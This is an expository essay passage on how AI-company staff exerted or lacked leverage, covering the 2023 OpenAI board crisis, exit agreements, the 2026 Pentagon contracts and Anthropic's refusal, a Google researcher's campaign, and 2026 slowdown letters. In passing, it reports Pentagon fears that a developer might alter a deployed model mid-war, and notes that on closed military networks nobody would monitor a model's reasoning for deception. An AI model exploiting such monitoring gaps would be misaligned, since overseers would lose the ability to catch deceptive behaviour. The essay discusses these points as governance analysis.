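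Meanwhile, defence work became more valuable and more respectable. In These Times cites research by the anthropologist Roberto González, who valued the five largest military and intelligence contracts with big technology companies from 2019 to 2022 at more than $62 billion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded many people in the industry that democracies needed better weapons. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons.

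Breese reports that Google backed down in 2026 over gagging former staff after Liguori challenged it. Some people who leave will therefore be freer to say why, which slightly reduces one of the employers' advantages.

Belfield began his paper with advice from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said in 2019 that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" because there weren't enough of them to go around. In 2025 the people Meta was trying to hire were still scarce, but few of them were maintaining cloud storage for the Israeli government.

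## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 and its aftermath

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced their board to bring back Sam Altman as chief executive in five days. Nearly all of them had threatened to leave for Microsoft if the board refused. They had the scarce skills that Google's protesters mostly lacked, but they were not objecting to what the company was building.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors' first duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. In principle they could dismiss a chief executive, or let the company fail, if the mission required it.

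### From Friday to Tuesday

Much of the detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of betraying its mission. The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, though Musk's lawyers had picked the exhibits to support his side.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor,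 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Several researchers had resigned by that night, and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of others had told Altman and Brockman they would do the same.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary for Altman's team, ready to file on Monday morning. The board was meanwhile discussing a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the merger would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He opposed it and the other directors were more open to it, but Anthropic saw practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

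On Sunday, talks about Altman's return broke down. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

The staff letter came out on Monday. The signers told the directors that the board was incapable of overseeing OpenAI, and that Microsoft had promised a job to every employee. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and would do so "imminently" unless the whole board stepped down, appointed two new independent directors, and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Early that day, Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of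 the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), although the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

On Tuesday Altman negotiated with the remaining directors while texting Microsoft's executives about who should replace them. That night OpenAI announced that he would return under a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. The staff didn't get everything they asked for, because D'Angelo stayed and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat. Altman also agreed to an investigation of his conduct. In March 2024 the law firm that carried it out concluded that his behaviour "did not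 mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

### What the staff had not been told

The testimony gives reason to question the early impressions that the letter was a spontaneous revolt and that the board had acted for no clear reason.

The directors largely kept their reasons to themselves. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Some of the complaints concerned safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, when the committee had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Other complaints were about his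 ownership of an investment fund and his treatment of colleagues. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

Mira Murati had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. She was also the first person to sign the letter demanding that the board resign, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own complaints had helped bring about Altman's dismissal.

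Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. In text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it. She told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". He and Murati were treating the letter as a bargaining tool, though this doesn't mean that Altman organised it or that the signers were insincere.

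### Why the threat worked

Microsoft's offer made it easy for staff to leave. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the whole team, including covering their unvested shares, would cost about $25 billion. That is more than $32 million per employee and nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but less than a third of the $86 billion valuation that investors were about to give the company. Other employers were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, asked OpenAI's staff to write to him directly, according to Fortune (2023).

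Nearly everyone signed, so the board could not have kept the company running with those who stayed. OpenAI's value lay mostly in what its people knew how to do together. It rented its computing power from Microsoft, which also had rights to its technology. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other", as Field and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. The studies of inventors who died suddenly suggest that he was right to want the whole team. By moving together, the staff would have kept their ability to work with each other and deprived OpenAI of it.

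The directors also had only a few days to find replacements. At least two executives had reportedly turned down the chief executive's job before Shear took it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had declined to combine the companies. With six months, the board might have published its evidence, recruited new managers and won over part of the staff. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", which suggests that the board had not prepared for a revolt.

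These conditions explain why OpenAI would have collapsed, but not why its board wanted to prevent that. At a meeting, the company's executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Directors who believed this could have accepted the loss of the entire staff. The letter quoted her remark as proof that the board was unfit, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that she had said something of the kind.

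Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission and "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to leave (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The directors therefore faced the replacement argument themselves. The work might have slowed down if the staff had scattered, but if they all moved to Microsoft, they would carry on with the same work under the same chief executive, without a nonprofit board above them.

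The same threat would be hard to make on behalf of safety, because Microsoft was willing to spend $25 billion on staff who meant to go on building. No employer would pay that much for researchers who planned to stop. People who want a laboratory to be more careful could threaten to move together to a stricter rival, which would hurt the laboratory but not necessarily slow the technology. They could also threaten to leave the field, but each would then have to give up the field's pay.

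### Money and pressure to sign

Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at the $86 billion valuation, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. The sale went ahead after he returned. Nobody has shown how many people signed the letter because of the sale. When questioned by Musk's lawyer, Sutskever said he had not worried that weekend about losing his own shares. By May 2026 his shares were worth around $7 billion, according to CTech.

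Some employees probably also felt social pressure to sign. Hundreds were posting hearts online in support of Altman, so colleagues could notice who had not. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. She had a strong motive to believe the letter overstated his support, and no independent survey of the signers exists to check her claim.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he testified that he signed because he felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed". Each new signature made it more likely that OpenAI would collapse if the board held firm, which gave the remaining employees more reason to sign. The count could therefore have climbed from 500 to 747 in a day even if many of the later signers had doubts about Altman. The 97% signing rate is good evidence that almost nobody wanted the company to fall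 apart, but weaker evidence of what employees thought about the dismissal.

### Defending a company or disabling a check

One reading is that employees rescued a working company from a reckless board. The directors dismissed Altman without hearing his side or Brockman's. Much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand. He took Murati's word for several episodes without speaking to the people involved, and later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. After the dismissal, the directors refused to explain their decision to 770 people whose jobs were at stake, and considered handing the company to a competitor. An employee who cared a great deal about safety could reasonably have decided that this board would not provide it.

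On the other reading, the staff disabled the one body that could overrule the company's management for the sake of the mission. The directors had found that they could not trust what the chief executive told them, including about safety reviews, so they could not supervise him. Removing him was their strongest power. When they used it, the employees and the largest investor reversed the decision, and three of the four directors who had made it lost their seats. Toner said that one of the company's lawyers had also tried to intimidate her into resigning, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

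The choice of new directors supports the second reading. Nadella told Altman that he objected to appointing Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud during the Maven protest, and the investor Bing Gordon. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that the board could have ignored his objections (GeekWire). He had mostly proposed general business leaders because, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety". In his first statement as chair, Taylor (2023) said the board would focus on stabilising the company, finding more directors and improving governance.

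The two readings are compatible. The board had serious grounds for concern but handled them badly, and most signatories had seen only the bad handling. If the directors had published their examples on the Friday, or if Murati had told her team what she had told Sutskever, fewer people would probably have signed, though perhaps still enough to force the board out.

The letter didn't slow or redirect the technology, and none of its demands were about what OpenAI built. It may even have removed a small chance of a slowdown. Shear had publicly argued for slower AI development before he took the job, and a merger would have put Amodei in charge. But Shear also said he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's products, and he denied that the board had dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. So it is far from clear that OpenAI would have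 moved more slowly under him, and most of its researchers would have been at Microsoft.

### The exit agreements

The next conflict, six months later, was over what people could say after leaving. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares in the company they had already earned. For many people at OpenAI, these shares were worth far more than their savings.

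Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in the governance division, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In May the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause that let the company cancel equity, and critics accused him of lying. Within about a week OpenAI dropped the clause and told former employees that it would not take their vested shares or hold them to their promise to stay silent.

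Kokotajlo could not threaten to quit, since he had already left, and nobody is known to have organised a walkout. But the complaint carried an implicit threat. Every employee would leave one day, so the clause endangered the savings even of people who had no worries about AI, and it gave recruits a reason to choose a competitor. Fortune (2024) listed the agreements among several scandals that were damaging public trust in OpenAI, in the same month that two leaders of its safety work resigned. Dropping the clause also required little of OpenAI. The company said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, so it gave up a means of intimidation without changing its products or plans.

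Kokotajlo's refusal mattered because it left at least one former insider free to speak under his own name.

### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

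- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies could have adopted all four principles without delaying any products, but the signers had almost no bargaining power. Only four still worked at OpenAI, and they signed anonymously. They therefore couldn't credibly threaten to leave, and they didn't try. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, but it did not commit to the principles.

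The gap between 747 signatures and four doesn't measure how many employees worried about safety. Supporting Altman in November was the safe choice for an employee's career and shares, whereas criticising the company in June put both at risk. The organisers of the June letter also never circulated it to the whole staff, so most people had no chance to sign it.

Legislators were more receptive. In September 2025 California passed a law that protects employees responsible for safety at the largest AI developers if they report catastrophic risks, and requires those developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law covers part of what the signers had asked for. Their letter gave legislators first-hand accounts of the problem, but other groups had also lobbied for the law, so it is hard to tell how much the letter added.

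### The fight over the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under the original plan the nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them be heard in Musk's lawsuit, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI had used that control to recruit people like them. Some former staff also signed an open letter to the attorneys general who supervise charities in California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

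On 5 May OpenAI changed its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October, leaving the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the new corporation and Microsoft with 27%, according to The Next Web. The foundation controls the corporation despite its minority stake.

The former employees had no labour to withhold. The credible threat came from the two attorneys general, who could have gone to court to block the conversion. OpenAI said it had changed course after talking to their offices and to civic leaders. Microsoft also had a contractual right to approve the restructuring. The former staff could tell the officials what OpenAI had promised the people it hired, with more authority than outsiders could have. They may have strengthened the officials' case, but the officials were also under similar pressure from Musk's lawsuit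 and a coalition of California charities.

Current employees would have had more leverage, but they had less reason to use it because many owned shares. The restructuring removed the limits on what investors could earn, so an employee who opposed it would have been fighting to keep a restriction on the value of the company's shares. Those limits had never been tight, however. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies.

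The foundation may have little control in practice. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff pointed out that all but one of its directors also sit on the corporation's board, so the people who are supposed to supervise the business are nearly the same as those who run it. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The foundation's directors can still remove the corporation's board, but the directors in 2023 also had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and they could not keep him out once the staff and Microsoft had taken his side.

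## The Pentagon contracts of 2026: a company refuses and staff object

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude language models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Google signed an agreement two months later, although hundreds of its staff objected. One of them, the research scientist Alex Turner, resigned and described his efforts to stop the deal in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

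### What Anthropic would not allow

Most of the undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic allowed the military some uses that it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

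In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on domestic surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance laws did not account for what AI can do with data on Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. A better model would weaken the second argument, just as a better design removed the technical objection to the hydrogen bomb.

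Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category that Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which contradicted the first threat's implication that it could do without it.

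Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The punishment and the lawsuits

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, covered only national-security systems. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

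Michael had also written the memo that justified the designation, arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the military had installed it. Michael's best evidence was his account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, an arrangement that a commander would have good reason to dislike.

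Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon. But the second designation remained in force, and Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

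The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold that designation, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". At the hearing in May, his colleague Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to competitors' models, so the ruling depends on whether the Pentagon had particular reason to distrust Anthropic.

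The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

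The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. But it isn't a reason to make a company that sells boots to the Army stop using Claude for its accounts.

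Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Google had faced no comparable punishment when it gave up Project Maven in 2018. After February 2026, any company that considered refusing had to consider that it could lose much more than one contract.

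### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Hegseth was right that he could find other suppliers, since OpenAI announced its deal within hours. Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems took much longer. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days, or until 1 September, to do it. Huamani reported on 25 September that the court's ruling let the Pentagon continue the removal, so the department had apparently missed the deadline. Lin's injunction may have slowed the work.

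The war with Iran began the day after the ban, when Claude was still on the Pentagon's systems. Turner points out that even Amodei does not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike on the girls' school in Minab.

Parts of the government later adopted a newer Anthropic model. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. The government evidently found Anthropic easy to replace as a supplier of general-purpose language models, but was less willing to give up a model with unusual abilities.

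Anthropic told the court that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the ban. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, and Lin's injunction limited the damage.

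Nobody has published what the change cost the Pentagon. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products that relied on Claude. The government's response caused much of this expense. If Hegseth had accepted Amodei's offer of an orderly handover, contractors could have kept using Claude in their other work.

### The limits in other companies' contracts

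By early May six other companies had accepted terms of the kind that Anthropic turned down, according to Fortune (2026).

| Company | What happened in 2026 | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused the new terms on 26 February | No lethal autonomous warfare and no mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | Announced a deal on 27 February | The same two, according to OpenAI |
| Google | Signed a deal that the press reported on 27 April | A statement of what the military "should not" do, which Turner says is not binding |
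| xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon | Accepted by early May | Similar to Google's |

OpenAI's contract included at most a weak form of Anthropic's limits. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording, and Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Still, OpenAI wanted people to believe it had kept the same limits, and it might not have claimed this if Anthropic had quietly given them up. The pressure to make that claim seems to have faded by the time Google signed. Turner wrote that Google had agreed it could not veto any use and had promised to change its safety filters when the government asked.

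Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic but accepted the Pentagon's terms for its own products. Its managers apparently objected more to the government punishing a supplier than to the uses Anthropic had refused.

### Turner's search for someone irreplaceable

Turner first objected to a different contract. In January 2026 federal immigration officers shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He wanted Google to stop, but he doubted that a petition, a sit-in or even a mass resignation of engineers would work. He thought Google would hardly care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought it might be enough if ten of those people quit, or perhaps even one.

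Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on the Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as had Google DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. When Turner first wrote to Dean in February, Dean suggested emailing Hassabis and two other chief executives, Sundar Pichai of Google and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. None of them replied.

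When Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, Turner was about to attend a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked for help from its leader, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Russell agreed to seek a statement supporting Anthropic. The audience backed the idea almost unanimously in a show of hands, and the association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, promised to poll members, but the poll never took place. One reason Nitzberg gave Turner was that Anthropic had by then made its own statement. Yoshua Bengio, another famous AI researcher, also declined to comment publicly.

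Turner had more success inside Google. About 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Dean then joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Turner had recruited Dean and eight of the 18 DeepMind signers of the brief.

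This brief had two traceable effects. Lin's order cites a brief by 38 employees of AI companies, evidently the same one, as evidence that the government's actions could discourage experts from speaking about the dangers of AI. The New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported in March that the brief had added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. The officials remembered that Google had dropped Maven in 2018, and some worried that it would back out again.

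The employees who protested against Maven therefore still had some influence eight years later, even though Google had removed its weapons pledge. Their protest and the brief may have helped delay Google's deal until two months after OpenAI's. They may also have made the final terms worse, because a supplier known for backing out has more to prove. This could be one reason Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI.

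### The framework that nobody evaluated

Turner expected that if Dean objected, Pichai would offer him vague assurances. So Turner took holiday time to write a 25-page proposal that Dean could ask for instead. Its contract terms would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control, and the use of AI to profile people in bulk, while allowing uses such as missile defence.

Dean would have appointed a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. Google's cloud division, which stood to gain from the deals, would have had two seats. The body could not have blocked a contract or delayed one by more than ten days. But if managers overruled it, all of Google's AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report. Turner was trying to prevent a repeat of what happened to the 2018 principles.

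He raised the proposal with Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April he messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. They passed him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" contract.

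In late April more than 600 employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. Turner thought this was the wrong limit, but better than none. At 11:45 p.m. on the 27th, he learned from a chat group that Google had signed the deal. Google never announced it to its staff.

### Would a threat from Dean have stopped it?

The 600 signers made up well under 1% of Google's workforce, a far smaller share than had signed the Maven letter. They asked Google to refuse but did not threaten to leave. Even if they had, Google could have replaced most of them, and it had already dismissed protesters after the Nimbus sit-ins.

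Turner also says he didn't try to organise a group of senior people because Google could offer the most important of them a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving would achieve anything, and would stay. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, each new signature made the threat stronger. One person who is hard to replace doesn't have to rely on others to follow through.

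Some evidence suggests that Dean was such a person. He left Google that summer with three colleagues to found a company. In an August update to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner quotes a report that Pichai held several meetings to try to keep them. Pichai is not known to have tried to keep the people who signed the April letter. Dean said that the team wanted the fun and freedom of a startup, and nothing public links his departure to the Pentagon. If he did leave over the contract, he left too late to bargain over it.

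But it is far from certain that a threat would have worked. Turner had written a memo for senior managers on why Google was likely to give in to the government. Google sold a great deal to the government, faced antitrust cases, and had just watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from its customers. Pichai might have decided that losing Dean was the smaller risk. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework, so at most Dean could have gotten Google to walk away.

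If Google had walked away, the Pentagon would still have had xAI and OpenAI. Turner accepts this, but argues that a second large refusal could have encouraged other companies to hold out. The argument would have been stronger in February, before OpenAI signed. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all insisted on the same limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them or rely on far fewer suppliers. By late April, Google could no longer have forced that choice alone.

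### Why they held back

Turner believes that Dean never threatened to resign. He won't say what they discussed at lunch, but he infers this from the lack of binding terms, since he would expect a threat from Dean to have produced at least one. That is plausible, though Dean might have made a threat that failed. Turner warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of people, and he is plainly disappointed in many of the people he describes.

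He thinks the general silence was partly due to fear of the Trump administration. He rejects the more flattering explanation that people such as Russell were saving their influence for a more important moment. That might explain why someone avoids a public statement, but Turner had also asked Nitzberg for private introductions to decision-makers at Google, which would have used up very little influence, and got no reply.

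His other explanation is that people rarely step outside their roles. He imagines the role of a "responsible" research scientist as sending a worried message to a manager and going back to work. The managers' assurances probably made this easier, since anyone who believed Google would refuse had no reason to risk their career.

### Google's defence

After the deal, Hassabis told staff that Google's AI principles had not changed and that the test was still whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. He repeated his 2025 argument for working with governments to uphold democratic values. Turner objected that Hassabis had co-written the post that announced the end of the weapons pledge.

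Turner's objection to the test itself is more serious. Google can weigh a project's benefits and harms only if it knows what the project is. Its ethics review seems to work when it does know, since Google withdrew from bidding for a military drone contract that year. But under a contract for all lawful uses, Google agrees to the uses before it knows what they are, and the military has no duty to tell it afterwards.

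Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning it would send requests to the model without receiving the model itself. With ordinary customers, API access lets Google check requests for misuse. Turner guesses that for classified work Google installs servers inside the military's closed network, where Google's staff can't see the requests. If so, nobody trained to look for deception by the model would read its reasoning either, unless the military hired such people.

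Hassabis has a broader reason for staying involved. He once tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis came to think that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that mutual trust and involvement in decisions work better. OpenAI gives him some support, since its board removed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the decision last. Turner replies that people involved in a company's decisions face the same pressure with less transparency, and often own shares in the company. The contract supports Turner's argument, because although Hassabis may have prevented something worse, he got no binding limit on the two uses that Anthropic had refused.

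### The people who left

Turner found he could not work after Google signed, and he left. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account in July. By then he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said management had "lost its moral compass".

Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October partly over Project Nimbus, had also objected to the Pentagon deal. The day after it became public, she stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday, which Biddle calls a "personal sick-out". In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human". She wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would do more harm than good.

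None of the three is known to have worked on the Pentagon contract, so their departures probably took no labour away from it.

Liguori also talked to Biddle about unionization as a form of dissent. A union at DeepMind could help with the weakness Turner saw in coalitions, because its members would bargain together and a bonus for one member would not end the dispute. It could also protect people who can't afford to resign. But a union gets most of its strength from numbers, so it would need to include enough of the scarce researchers for a strike to delay Gemini.

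## Warnings and resignations over the pace of AI in 2026

The Google employees who opposed the Pentagon deal objected to what one customer might do with AI, but many researchers were more worried about how fast AI was improving. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow it down, although none of them refused to work on AI. Jacob Coxon did refuse six weeks later, when he resigned from Anthropic, where he had helped to train models. His posts about resigning reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

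### The letter that executives signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by AI staff, warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. It asked the US government to "support an international effort" that would produce technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the means to slow down later, but Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that they were not asking anyone to do so yet. Stan counted 1,134 names on the first day, the letter's website lists 1,171, and KEYT put the number at nearly 1,400 in September.

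Many of the signers ran the work that worried them. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders (Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann). The chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman) also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours.

The signers spoke out without refusing or threatening to stop work, whereas OpenAI staff threatened in 2023 to leave for Microsoft. The signers said that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. This is the replacement argument applied to companies rather than individual researchers. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

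A joint threat, however, would not have been unilateral, because staff from at least four rival labs had signed the same page. They could have promised to stop training more capable models once, say, half of the researchers at each lab had promised the same, so nobody would have had to go first. Such a promise would have been hard to draft, and many signers would probably have dropped out, perhaps starting with the executives.

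The executives' signatures helped the letter in Washington, where officials could hardly dismiss it as the complaint of a few unhappy employees. Junior staff could also sign without fearing for their jobs. But the same signatures left the letter with almost no force inside the companies. Staff pressure an employer by asking for something it doesn't want to give, and these employers had agreed at once. Signing a letter that the boss has also signed is little evidence of whether an employee would give up pay for the cause.

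Anthropic had apparently needed no persuading, since it already wanted AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro had published a post on self-improving AI. The letter mainly put scientists from rival companies on record as agreeing. Meta declined to comment on the letter, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

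### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving, and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026) reported the resignation in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

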